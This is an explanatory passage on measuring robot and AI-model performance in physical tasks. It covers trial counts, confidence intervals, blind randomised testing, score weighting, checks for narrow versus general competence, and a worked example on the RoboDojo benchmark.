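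Whether the model or the teleoperator is better depends on the consequences of a failure. If reliability means the share of attempts that succeed, the model fails about 1.25 times a minute and the teleoperator about once every ten minutes. The model still moves more items per hour if each failure stops the work for less than about 38 seconds, but the teleoperator moves more if failures take longer to clear up. The model would be the better choice for spoons that land on the table, but not for glass bottles.

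The teleoperator would do better than the model on human-relative throughput. If every failure were unrecoverable and attempts took equally long whether or not they succeeded, the model's restricted mean would be 79 seconds and the teleoperator's 42. The model would therefore score about 53% of human level when each failure counts as four minutes, compared with 168% on speed alone. A developer who quotes either figure should give the other too.

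Neither figure compares the model with an ordinary worker. If bare hands are still four times as fast as teleoperation, a worker would make about 7.4 placements a minute, more than twice the model's rate.

### How many trials a result needs

A robot that succeeds in nine of ten trials and one that succeeds in 63 of 70 both have an observed success rate of 90%, but the second result is much more informative. An exact 95% binomial interval quantifies the difference. Its lower end is the true success rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as bad would occur 2.5% of the time.

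| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% to 100% |
| 63 of 70 | 80.5% to 95.9% |

A robot that succeeds in nine of ten trials might still fail almost half the time in the long run, and even one that succeeds in all ten might fail nearly a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure.

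Most published tests of physical robots are far smaller than this. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 papers on vision-language-action models and similar policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical and that none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Positronic Robotics' *How do you know if you're making progress?* calls a success rate from so few trials "an anecdote", which is harsh but fair when the policies being compared perform similarly.

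Telling two policies apart takes more trials than measuring one. The table gives roughly how many trials each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. Running both policies from the same starting positions helps, because an easy or hard position then affects both. Arkhangelskiy says that detecting a five-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials for each kind of object, depending on how often the two policies disagree. His formula gives about half as many pairs, so the range seems to count both trials in each pair.

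#### Comparing whole curves

An evaluator can learn more from each trial by comparing the full curves with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between them. For the invented robots, the largest gap is 60 percentage points, at 15 seconds, so the statistic is 0.6. The gap is zero at 30 seconds, so comparing success rates at that point would not reveal a difference between the robots, however many trials the evaluator ran.

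On PhAIL's data, this test had an 80% chance of separating GR00T from ACT with 25 trials per kind of object, and π0.5 from ACT with 30. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds did not reach an 80% chance of separating either pair with 30 trials. No method could separate π0.5 from GR00T, and doing so would probably take about 45 trials per kind of object. Arkhangelskiy reports that comparing curves needs about 30 times fewer trials than comparing success rates. The reduction looks closer to fifteenfold if his paired figures count each pair twice, and he notes that its size depends on the shapes of these particular curves. It would be smaller for two policies that work at the same speed and differ only in how often they drop things.

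The statistic can show that policies differ, but not which is better. To judge that, the evaluator has to choose a score, such as human-relative throughput, and in doing so decide how heavily to penalize failure.

#### Trials that are not independent

The exact interval for 63 of 70 holds only if the 70 trials are independent. If they were seven runs of ten placements each, one badly placed bin could spoil all ten results in a run, and the uncertainty would be larger. Arkhangelskiy therefore uses a bootstrap that keeps each run together. A program randomly draws as many whole runs as the original test had, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

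The human teleoperator's narrow interval of 10.3 to 10.8 seconds likewise reflects differences between runs and does not measure how much another group of operators might differ.

The example claim about kitchen work, which allows a ten-point margin on each task, also needs many trials. If the robot and the cooks both have a true success rate of 90%, each side needs about 110 trials per task for an 80% chance of confirming that the robot is within the margin, with a 5% risk of passing a robot that is exactly ten points worse. For 20 tasks, that is about 2,200 robot trials, which would take about three weeks at the pace of the startup Pantograph's six robots. Twenty cooks who each do every task once provide only 20 trials per task, so the evaluator would have to recruit more cooks or accept a wider margin.

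### Blind trials in random order

More trials do not correct for conditions that favour one policy. If an evaluator tests one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, the light may have changed or the gripper's pads may have worn. PhAIL's software therefore chooses at random which policy runs next. The operator does not know which policy is running, so they cannot set up the bins more carefully for a favourite. The Toyota study used blind, randomised trials for similar reasons.

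Positronic also varied the positions of the camera and the destination bin. When they were on opposite sides of the table, the other bin partly blocked the camera's view.

| Policy | Items moved, camera and bin on the same side | Items moved, opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 57.8% | 35.6% |
| π0.5 | 51.1% | 45.0% |
| ACT | 35.6% | 31.6% |
| SmolVLA | 12.1% | 9.5% |

GR00T would have won by almost seven points if only the first arrangement had been used, and π0.5 would have won by more than nine if only the second had. The overall comparison was fair because each policy spent roughly half its trials in each arrangement, but a laboratory that keeps its camera on one side of the table could report either policy as the winner without noticing that the result depended on the camera's position.

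The scoring was less strictly blind. Software and the operator disagreed about the number of successes in 42% of trials, and the person who then reviewed the videos could sometimes recognise a policy from the way it moved. The risk of bias is small here because the operator's count stood and the reviewer mainly determined the time of each placement. The risk would be larger for a task such as folding a shirt, where someone has to judge whether the result is neat enough.

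### Partial credit and weighting

Progress scores can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two robots put a cup on a shelf and earn credit for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing it. Robot A completes five of ten trials and only reaches the cup in the others. Robot B completes three and fails at the last step in the other seven, so it can score higher than Robot A despite completing fewer trials.

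| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 30% |
| Progress score, all steps worth 25% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Progress score, placing worth 70% and other steps 10% each | 55% | 51% |

Robot B scores much higher than Robot A when every step earns equal credit, but slightly lower when placing the cup earns most of the credit. Someone who wants cups on shelves would choose Robot A, while a developer choosing which robot to keep improving might prefer Robot B because it has only one step left to fix.

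Rankings on real leaderboards can also depend on the measure used. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, the policy HiDream-O1-Embodied has a higher success rate than Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (39.9% versus 36.8%) but a lower score (50.5 versus 51.9). The score apparently includes partial credit. Even with 1,200 trials per policy, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could explain either ordering.

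Stanford ranks entries to its BEHAVIOR Challenge by partial credit, arguing that this is smoother and more reliable than a success rate. That is a good argument when tasks are very hard. If two policies fail every trial, their success rates are equal, and only partial credit can show that one usually gets as far as opening the cupboard.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 in Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, including credit for unfinished work. Laurente-Ticong reports that the model completed 61 of its 100 attempts. If each completed attempt earned full marks, the other 39 earned an average of about a quarter of full marks.

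The weight given to each group of tasks matters just as much. Suppose a test has 30 tasks that involve moving objects and ten that involve assembly. One robot succeeds at 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and another at 60% of both. The first robot wins by 65% to 60% if every task counts equally, but loses by 50% to 60% if each group does. Weighting tasks equally suits a buyer whose work resembles the test's mix of tasks, but weighting groups equally is better for a claim of general ability, because otherwise a developer could raise its robot's average by adding more tasks like those the robot already does well.

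PhAIL's two leading policies swap ranks between metrics for a similar reason. Human-relative throughput weights spoons, towels, scissors and batteries equally, which puts π0.5 half a point ahead. The restricted mean pools all the placements, and on that metric GR00T leads by half a second. Both gaps are far smaller than the uncertainty, so the two policies are best treated as tied.

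## Checking whether a high score reflects general or narrow competence

Even a precise success rate on sensibly weighted tasks may not show whether a robot has a broad ability or has only learned those tasks. For example, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges in September 2025, and he and the company that completed most of them interpreted the results differently.

### Holson's household challenges

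In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson set a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events: doors, laundry, tool use, fingertip work and wet cleaning. He wanted tasks that robots could not yet learn from demonstrations. He thought the usual training method left robots with no feel for force at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only one to three centimetres. A robot can fold a towel despite these limits, but he did not expect one to turn a key or peel an orange.

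The first robot to do a task autonomously wins the medal. An uncut video at normal speed must show the robot doing the task, and the robot may take up to ten times as long as Holson did. Only one successful video is required, so a robot that usually fails can still win.

Physical Intelligence published its attempt that December. Scientific American credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, but that count seems to include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool. This broke the rules, and the company does not count it. Without the orange, the total is ten. The company's version of the task with keys was also easier than Holson's. He wanted the keys dropped into the robot's hand, where it would have to turn the right one around without putting them down, but the company's robot picked its key up from a table.

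Physical Intelligence achieved its 52% average success rate by fine-tuning on less than nine hours of data for most tasks. It considers the challenges a good test of generalist ability partly because they vary widely and no robot had done them before. Holson was impressed but more cautious. He told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, sock or lighting, and that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

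Both readings are reasonable. The company has good evidence that its pretrained model is a useful starting point for many kinds of task, while Holson's doubt is about the fine-tuned policies in the videos, and the company reported no trials that would settle it. The company's comparison model, which never succeeded, had no robot pretraining, so its failure does not show whether the breadth of the pretrained model's training mattered or only the amount. Testing a model with equally long pretraining on a single kind of task, such as folding, would help to separate the two.

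#### The second set

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson responded with 15 harder tasks. Some need speed, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammering a nail flush with the wood, and throwing a yo-yo. Others need long sequences or very fine control, such as putting on a duvet cover (within 46 minutes), separating an egg using its shell, and sorting a poker hand while hiding it from an opponent. Commenters had complained that cleaning robots just waved a sponge around, so one task is to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

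It is unclear whether any robot has completed a task from the second set. In April 2026, the Chinese company RobotEra reported beating Physical Intelligence on three tasks from the first set, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). RobotEra's robot peeled the orange by hand. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, against 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence. The robot also learned to turn a sock inside out from 120 training samples instead of 176.

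Peeling an orange without a tool and needing less data are both real advances. But Holson accepts new challengers who are at least 25% faster than the current winner, which gives teams a reason to keep practising a task they can already do.

### How narrow systems get high scores

The simplest way to score well without general competence is to train a separate policy for each task. A company with ten specialist policies can release ten videos, and viewers may think they are watching one versatile robot. In their survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain note that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe and 3,000 to teach it a messier version. The robot succeeded 70% of the time on the easy version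 and 40% on the messier one, and the company did not show it lacing other shoes.

A long list of tasks may also need only one skill. Putting a cup on a shelf, a toy in a box and a shirt in a basket count as three tasks on a score sheet, but a robot does all three by picking something up and putting it down. Warehouse robots handle thousands of kinds of objects with over 99% reliability, but that is weak evidence that they could tie a knot.

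Developers can also arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Rivière and Denain describe a Berkeley robot that helped to assemble a simple shelf, but a person did all the screwing and the last plank had purpose-built handles. The cooking robot Zippy works with ingredients that people have already peeled and cut. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's humanoid moved more than 90,000 metal parts in a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory, which added safety barriers and improved its 5G coverage. Such changes make sense in a factory, which can stay the same for years, but they make the result a misleading guide to how the robot would do in a home.

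#### The World Humanoid Robot Games

When a contest announces its events in advance, teams can prepare for them. More than 2,000 robots competed in about 50 events at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds on the first day, the faster one in 9.39 seconds. Fung reports a later time of 8.64 seconds in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box*. Most of the sprinters failed to stop at the finish, and a robot in the weightlifting event hit the judges' table.

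A sprinting robot runs in a clear, straight lane, so its developers can prepare for nearly everything it will encounter. Longer races can be just as controlled. Scientific American (2026) reports that at a half-marathon in April 2026, only 38% of the entries ran autonomously, and all the robots ran on a dedicated course their teams had rehearsed, followed by support crews. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, warned after the race that people see a robot do one thing well and assume it has a human's general competence. The assumption usually works for people, because a person who can sprint also has related abilities, such as stopping.

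About half of the events in Beijing were practical, such as sorting books, laying bricks and picking up beans with tweezers. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers them the true test because small things go wrong, such as a cable lying at an awkward angle or a package shifting. The robots did worse in these events and struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026).

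Practical events such as bricklaying are better evidence of usefulness than a sprint, but teams can practise for them too. Folding laundry, which Fung proposes as the more telling test, has the same problem, since developers have practised it more than almost any other chore. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics had a robot fold over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. Holson had already warned that laundry suits current training methods unusually well, and that a robot that can fold clothes may be able to do little else.

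As a counterexample, one humanoid at the Games played tennis against a person and adjusted to shots that could not be known in advance. That is better evidence of adaptability than a sprint can provide, though only within tennis.

#### An average that hides two extremes

Artificial Analysis' humanoid test of November 2026 shows how an average score can hide gaps in ability. Nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated robot with three-fingered hands, while a separate controller kept it balanced. After practice runs, the models faced new layouts and lighting, so they could not have earned their scores by memorising scenes.

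GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71, well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which came second with 57.5. But all nine models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports that in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack.

All nine models were perfect at navigation, which adds ten points to each model's score if the ten tasks count equally. That is about a third of the 29.1 points scored by Claude Fable 5.1, which came last. Astra also did extremely well at the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor belt. If it completed all ten attempts at those three tasks and at navigation, the four tasks account for 40 of its 61 completed attempts, and it completed 21 of 60 attempts, or 35%, on the other six.

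Task names can also mislead. Whenever a model succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms and never closed its fingers around it. This method works for boxes, but an evaluator who listed the task under "grasping" would have credited the models with a skill they did not use.

### How often robots have shown transfer

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed 14 kinds of robot work and concluded that developers rarely demonstrate transfer. They found reasonable evidence of it in two of six household tasks, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and DYNA's robot folded clothes in an office lobby and a car park. In tidying, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes, performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes.

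Several of the survey's task definitions required transfer. A robot that inserts keys must use keys and locks it did not train on. A robot that assembles furniture must not have trained on that model of furniture. A cooking robot must learn a new simple recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, building on recipes it already knows. No robot had attempted the cooking test.

A company whose robot could use any key would have a strong commercial reason to show it using several. The lack of such demonstrations was therefore some evidence that robots didn't have this ability, at least in early 2026. It wasn't proof, because companies film what looks good and may not bother with controlled tests, so a robot may be able to do things it is rarely shown doing.

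In September 2026, Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Market Business News reports that they completed 56% of trials, with no credit for partly finished tasks. A version without pretraining on the company's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. Figure kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same, so the pretraining very probably caused the improvement.

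This is strong evidence of transfer to new homes but weaker evidence of transfer to new tasks, because the robots had already trained on these chores elsewhere. The human recordings may also include many people making beds, in which case part of the gain came from more examples of the same chore.

### When a general system fails for other reasons

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a system is narrow when its body or its connection to the robot caused the failure. Physical Intelligence's gripper is too wide to fit inside a sleeve, so its robot could not have hung up Holson's inside-out dress shirt however good its policy was. The gripper could not peel an orange either, but the robot managed it with a metal tool, a difference that scoring both tasks as zero would have hidden.

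Missing sensors are a less reliable excuse, because Physical Intelligence's robots used only cameras to do tasks that Holson had expected to require touch. Cameras close to the fingers can show rubber fingertips bending and bread flattening under the knife, and a policy can apparently learn to judge force from these images.

Delay is a serious problem for language models. In an NVIDIA test on the RoboLab tasks, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision when it controlled the simulated arm directly. It still succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). An 18-second delay doesn't prevent a robot from picking up a block on a table, but it is too long for catching a thrown egg. If Astra failed to catch the egg, that would be evidence that it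 is slow, but almost no evidence about how well it understands eggs.

A language model can also have good judgement about a task but lack the fine control to carry it out. Anthropic found that models handled objects far better when they worked through a pretrained robot policy than when they controlled the movements directly. Earlier models interfered so much that they lost most of the policy's benefit. The best models kept most of it and improved results on tasks the policy could not do alone.

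An evaluator can often find the cause of a robot's failures by checking what they have in common. If the robot fails at every task that needs thin fingers, including tasks it trained on, the gripper is the likely cause. If it does familiar tasks that need thin fingers but fails at unfamiliar ones, the likely cause is its training. As a second check, a person can teleoperate the same robot.

### Controls against narrow training

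The first control is to use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for every task. The developer submits one set, which prevents it from swapping in a different specialist model each time. If the claim allows some training for each task, that training always starts from a fresh copy of the submitted weights and follows the same procedure.

Freezing the system is not enough by itself, because a developer could put 20 specialist policies into one file with a switch that chooses between them based on the instruction. The evaluator therefore also needs tasks that the developer has not seen, with the same limit on preparation for each, such as 30 minutes of robot data and two hours of an engineer's time. Without that limit, the developer could spend a day on easy tasks and a month on whichever one the robot keeps failing.

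To see how much the general system contributes, the evaluator trains a specialist baseline, a simple single-task policy, on the same 30 minutes of data. If the baseline does as well as the general system, the broad pretraining made no visible difference on that task. Figure made a similar comparison in 30 homes, but it removed the human pretraining data from a large model instead of starting with a small one. Training a second specialist on plentiful data can show whether the task is learnable on that robot.

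The strictest control is to leave a whole family of tasks out of the training data. Leaving out one towel tests little if the robot has folded hundreds of others, so the developer would have to leave out everything made of cloth. For a large pretrained model, this can mean repeating the pretraining, which few developers will do for an outside test. An evaluator can instead search the developer's data and choose a family of tasks that rarely appears there.

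Finally, the evaluator reports results by family. NVIDIA does something similar on the RoboLab leaderboard, which lists each policy's results for three groups of trials. The policy π0-FAST succeeded in 23.3% of trials in the first group, 8.8% in the second and 6.4% in the third. A single average would not show this more than threefold difference.

### Two systems that tie on known tasks

In this invented example, systems A and B control identical two-armed robots. The published test has 20 kitchen tasks in four families: pouring, wiping, stacking and opening. Both developers have had a year to prepare. The evaluator then freezes the systems and adds eight undisclosed tasks from the same four families, followed by four from a fifth family, twisting. Each new task comes with 30 minutes of robot data. Every task gets 20 trials.

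| Test | System A | System B | Specialist baseline | Person teleoperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 published tasks, any number of models | 80% | 81% | – | – |
| Same tasks, one frozen model | 80% | 76% | – | – |
| Eight undisclosed tasks, known families | 66% | 41% | 35% | 96% |
| Four undisclosed tasks, held-out family | 45% | 14% | 13% | 94% |

The one-point difference on the published tasks is within sampling error. Each system had 400 trials, so the standard error of the difference is nearly three points. More trials would measure the difference more precisely but would not explain why the scores are so close.

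Freezing the weights barely helps distinguish the two systems either, because B's developer had already combined 20 trained specialists into one model, which lowered B's score by five points.

The undisclosed tasks do separate A from B. A scores 25 points higher than B in the known families, and B scores only six points higher than a specialist that started from scratch. With 160 trials each, those six points could easily be due to chance. B's year of preparation evidently gave it 20 skills but little that helps with new ones. The robot's body doesn't explain B's result, because people teleoperating it succeeded in almost every trial.

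A's 45% on twisting is harder to interpret. Suppose it unscrewed a jar lid in 18 of 20 trials and a bottle cap in 16, but turned a pepper mill in only two and a tap in none. Then A can quickly learn to remove lids, perhaps because its pretraining included many of them, but has shown almost no ability on the other twisting tasks. The evaluator could report that A learns new tasks of familiar kinds much faster than a specialist does, and that it transferred to part of one new family of tasks. To support a broader claim, the evaluator would need to hold out other families too.

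A restaurant that needs only the 20 published tasks still has no reason to pay more for A.

### What correlations between tasks can show

Another way to look for general ability is to test many systems on many tasks and check whether those that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have done this with people since Charles Spearman found in 1904 that scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. They call the shared part a general factor. In the simplest model, with all scores standardised,

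score of system i on task j = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here g is the system's general ability, λ is how strongly the task depends on it, and e is everything specific to that system and task. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between scores on two tasks is the product of their λ values, so tasks with λ values of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72.

Language models fit this pattern fairly well. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that the models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, so the group can combine them into one index. Robotics has no such index yet, according to Understanding Robots, and there are signs that one factor would not be enough. On the RoboDojo benchmark, GPT-6 Astra was strong on tasks that needed general knowledge and weak on those that needed precision, while the best specialised models had the opposite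 strengths and weaknesses.

Other robot results look more unified. For the five policies that NVIDIA ranks 17th to 21st on RoboLab, success rates in the three groups of trials correlate at between 0.92 and nearly 1. But five policies is a small sample, and every task involves moving rigid objects around a table with one arm. The groups also overlap, since their sizes add up to 1,480 and each policy had only 1,200 trials. Counting the same trial in two groups automatically raises the correlation between them.

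With a large and varied sample of systems, a strong correlation between scores on different tasks would be useful for prediction. If scores with cloth predicted scores with cables, an evaluator could run fewer cable trials. But the correlation would not show why the scores go together. One possible reason is that a well-funded developer may collect more data of every kind. Understanding Robots links the pattern in language models to their developers all optimising for much the same work, mainly coding and agentic tasks.

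Scores on different tasks can correlate even when no general ability exists, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated, equally important skills, and each task draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tasks will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. A statistician would find a general factor in those scores, although each system has only a collection of separate skills.

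The method also misses gaps that all systems share, such as laundry in Artificial Analysis' test. A task on which all systems get the same score cannot correlate with anything, so laundry would have to be left out of an analysis based on completed loads. The remaining tasks could show a strong general factor even if no model could load a washing machine.

A correlation across 50 systems does not establish that the next one will fit the pattern. Its developer may have trained it only on cloth, and then a high score with towels would be a poor guide to its ability with cables. An evaluator judging a single robot still has to test it on several families of tasks.

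### Block's argument about stored responses

The philosopher Ned Block gave a more basic reason to doubt behavioural tests in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was attacking the idea that a system is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation, as in the test proposed by Alan Turing. His argument runs as follows:

1. A conversation of limited length, say an hour, can go only a finite number of ways, because people can type only so much in an hour.
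2. Programmers could therefore, in principle, list every possible course of the conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible.
3. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line.
4. The machine would pass the test, but it would only be looking things up. Block wrote that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence on display is the programmers'.

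He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot define it. The argument also applies to any finite robot test, because a table could list every possible series of camera images and the movement to make after each one.

One objection is that nobody could build the table. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. A series of three such images has about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those images would never occur, but a real camera has millions of pixels and takes many pictures a second. Block replies that his machine only has to be possible in principle, because he is refuting a definition. He is right about that, but an evaluator wants to know what probably produced this robot's score, and can rule out a table too large to build.

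Small lookup tables are a practical problem because a robot may need only one stored movement per task to score highly on a test that hardly varies. This was enough for policies that had memorised LIBERO's layouts.

Limiting the robot's experience helps show whether a high score reflects general competence. Suppose an evaluator builds a box with ten parts, each with two possible settings, which gives 1,024 versions. The robot gets demonstrations of 50 versions and is then tested on versions drawn at random from the full set. A system that can only replay exact matches would open at most 50 of the 1,024, or about 5%. If the robot opens 60%, it must be doing more than replaying demonstrations.

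A high score may still require little adaptation. A program that replays the closest match could open many versions if most settings hardly affect the movement. The evaluator should therefore include settings that reverse the movement, such as whether a peg slides left or right. A system like MT3, which retrieves a recorded motion and aligns it with a new object, combines stored motions with a method for adapting them. When the test requires more adaptation, less of the system's success can come from storage.

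A limit on experience has to cover engineering and pretraining as well as the robot's own practice, because Block's machine never practises and its programmers write every response in advance. Outsiders can rarely check the pretraining, however. Even a limit that covers everything makes a lookup table very unlikely rather than logically impossible, so Block's conclusion about definitions still holds.

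His argument also suggests looking at how the robot works, not only how it scores. An evaluator with access to the system can feed it false information and watch what changes. For example, if the evaluator edits the camera images so that a peg on the right appears on the left, a robot that uses its cameras should reach left, while one replaying a stored movement will reach wherever the peg was in the recording.

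## A worked example: the RoboDojo benchmark in 2026

RoboDojo is a robot benchmark that researchers at the University of Hong Kong, UC Berkeley, Tsinghua and more than a dozen other institutions published in July 2026. It includes simulated tasks, physical tasks, a human comparison and a group of tasks with unfamiliar instructions, so almost every check described so far applies to it. In July the best policy completed fewer than one in ten simulated trials. By November a language model had a nearly perfect score on some of the physical tasks.

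### How the benchmark works

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, divided into five groups:

- **Generalisation (12 tasks):** familiar tasks such as folding clothes. In half of the trials the lighting, background and objects change, and up to 25 irrelevant items clutter the table.
- **Precision (8 tasks):** work with little room for error, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes.
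- **Long-horizon (8 tasks):** sequences of dependent steps, such as sorting several objects into different places.
- **Memory (6 tasks):** the right action depends on something the robot saw earlier. In one task, it watches another arm put objects into a basket and has to repeat the order.
- **Open (8 tasks):** the training data contains the necessary skills but not these instructions. One example is to pick up a named object from among several.

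Developers receive 100 demonstrations of each of the 34 tasks in the first four groups, and another 100 recordings of simple picking and placing in varied scenes. The whole set lasts 20.7 hours, or about 35 minutes per task. Developers receive no demonstrations of the Open tasks.

Each policy gets 50 trials per task, 2,100 in all. The overall figure is the average of the five groups, so the larger groups don't count for more.

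The physical part has 18 tasks, six on each of three two-armed robots. Each task has 100 demonstrations (about an hour) and ten trials. Before each trial, an evaluator overlays a stored picture of the scene on the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score the recording without knowing which policy they are watching.

The main leaderboard uses published layouts, and hidden layouts serve only as a consistency check. The check should catch a policy that has memorised the public scenes, but developers still have more room to tune than they would with a fully hidden test. To get a verified entry under the July rules, a developer also has to release the model and its code.

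### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested 30 trained policies in simulation. Three expert teleoperators did the same tasks in virtual reality, with the same time limits and definition of success. The table gives success rates, with the best policy for each row.

| Group | Best trained policy | Expert teleoperators |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 12.0% | 64.0% |
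| Long-horizon | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Average of the five groups | 8.80% | 76.03% |

Giving partial credit does little to close the gap between the policies and the people. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the policy with the best average, had a progress score of 13.1%, compared with 80.4% for the people.

The Open group comes closest to a test of adaptability, and no policy exceeded 2% on it. In July, though, this was weak evidence about transfer, because a policy that completes about a tenth of the tasks it has practised has few reliable skills to transfer. Its failures on new instructions may only reflect poor performance in general.

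The randomised scenes are easier to interpret, because the task stays the same. Hy-Embodied's progress score on the Generalisation tasks fell from 22.0% in standard scenes to 1.6% in randomised ones. The score for Spatial Forcing, a policy designed to use three-dimensional information, fell from 21.3% to 7.0%, and π0.5's fell from 20.9% to 5.8%. These policies had learned something about the tasks, but much of it depended on how the scene looked.

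On the physical robots, π0.5 did best of ten policies, with a success rate of 12.8% and a progress score of 22.9%. Expert teleoperators succeeded 100% of the time, so the robots' hardware doesn't explain the low scores. π0.5 completed 21.7% of trials on one robot and 3.3% on another, but each robot had its own six tasks, so we can't tell whether the second robot was harder to control or its tasks were harder.

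The simulated results predicted the physical ones only moderately well. Ranking the ten policies by progress score in each setting gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.58. InternVLA-A1 came 17th of 30 in simulation but second on the physical robots. Chen and colleagues did not design the two parts to match and trained the policies on separate data for each, so the correlation does not measure the simulator's accuracy.

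### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on all 42 simulated tasks, 50 times each, without any robot training. Before each movement, Astra received three camera images and the arms' positions, and chose where the grippers should go next. Ordinary motion-planning software then worked out the joint movements. Each trial allowed up to 100 such decisions by Astra.

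It came first on the 10 September leaderboard, ahead of 40 trained policies. The table compares its success rates with those of DM0.5, the best trained policy.

| Group | DM0.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Expert teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 11.0% | 30.5% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 16.8% | 4.0% | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | 19.5% | 8.3% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 47.4% | 38.7% | 74.3% |
| Open | 2.1% | 31.0% | 79.8% |
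| Average of the five groups | 19.3% | 22.5% | 76.0% |

Astra won two of the five groups and lost the other three. On seven tasks, including arranging number tiles to form the largest number and solving an equation, it succeeded at least 20% of the time while every trained policy stayed below 5%. On eight others, the reverse was true. One of these requires the robot to pick the mahjong tile that matches an opponent's play. Astra could choose the correct tile but never completed the task, while the best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time.

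Astra's first place is also less certain than one might expect from 2,100 trials. It led DM0.5 by 4.1 points in progress score (29.0% to 24.9%). If we treat the tasks in each group as a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error of that lead is about five points, so a different set of 42 tasks of the same kinds could easily have put DM0.5 ahead.

RoboDojo later split its simulated leaderboard, listing vision-language-action and world models separately from agents such as Astra, as Understanding Robots reports. This is sensible, since the two kinds of system are prepared so differently for the test. Readers who want to know which system works best still have to compare the two lists.

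Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, averaged only 0.9% and 1.9% through the same harness, so the harness alone cannot explain Astra's result.

#### Combining Astra with a trained policy

Since Astra and the trained policies fail at different things, a combination might do better than either. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested this on 50 RoboDojo instances. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the tasks supplied most of the movements, and Astra intervened to change the target, prepare a grasp or continue an unfinished task. The pair succeeded 24 times (48%), and Astra alone succeeded 13 times (26%). Published results for π0.5, reweighted to the same mix of tasks, suggest it would have succeeded on about 16% alone.

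Astra generated or corrected only 14% of the control steps. The trained policy evidently moved better than its success rate suggested and often needed only a correction. But the combination still relied on 100 demonstrations per practised task, so its 48% result is evidence of a better robot system but little evidence of how it would cope with a task nobody had demonstrated.

### From damaged hardware to 97%

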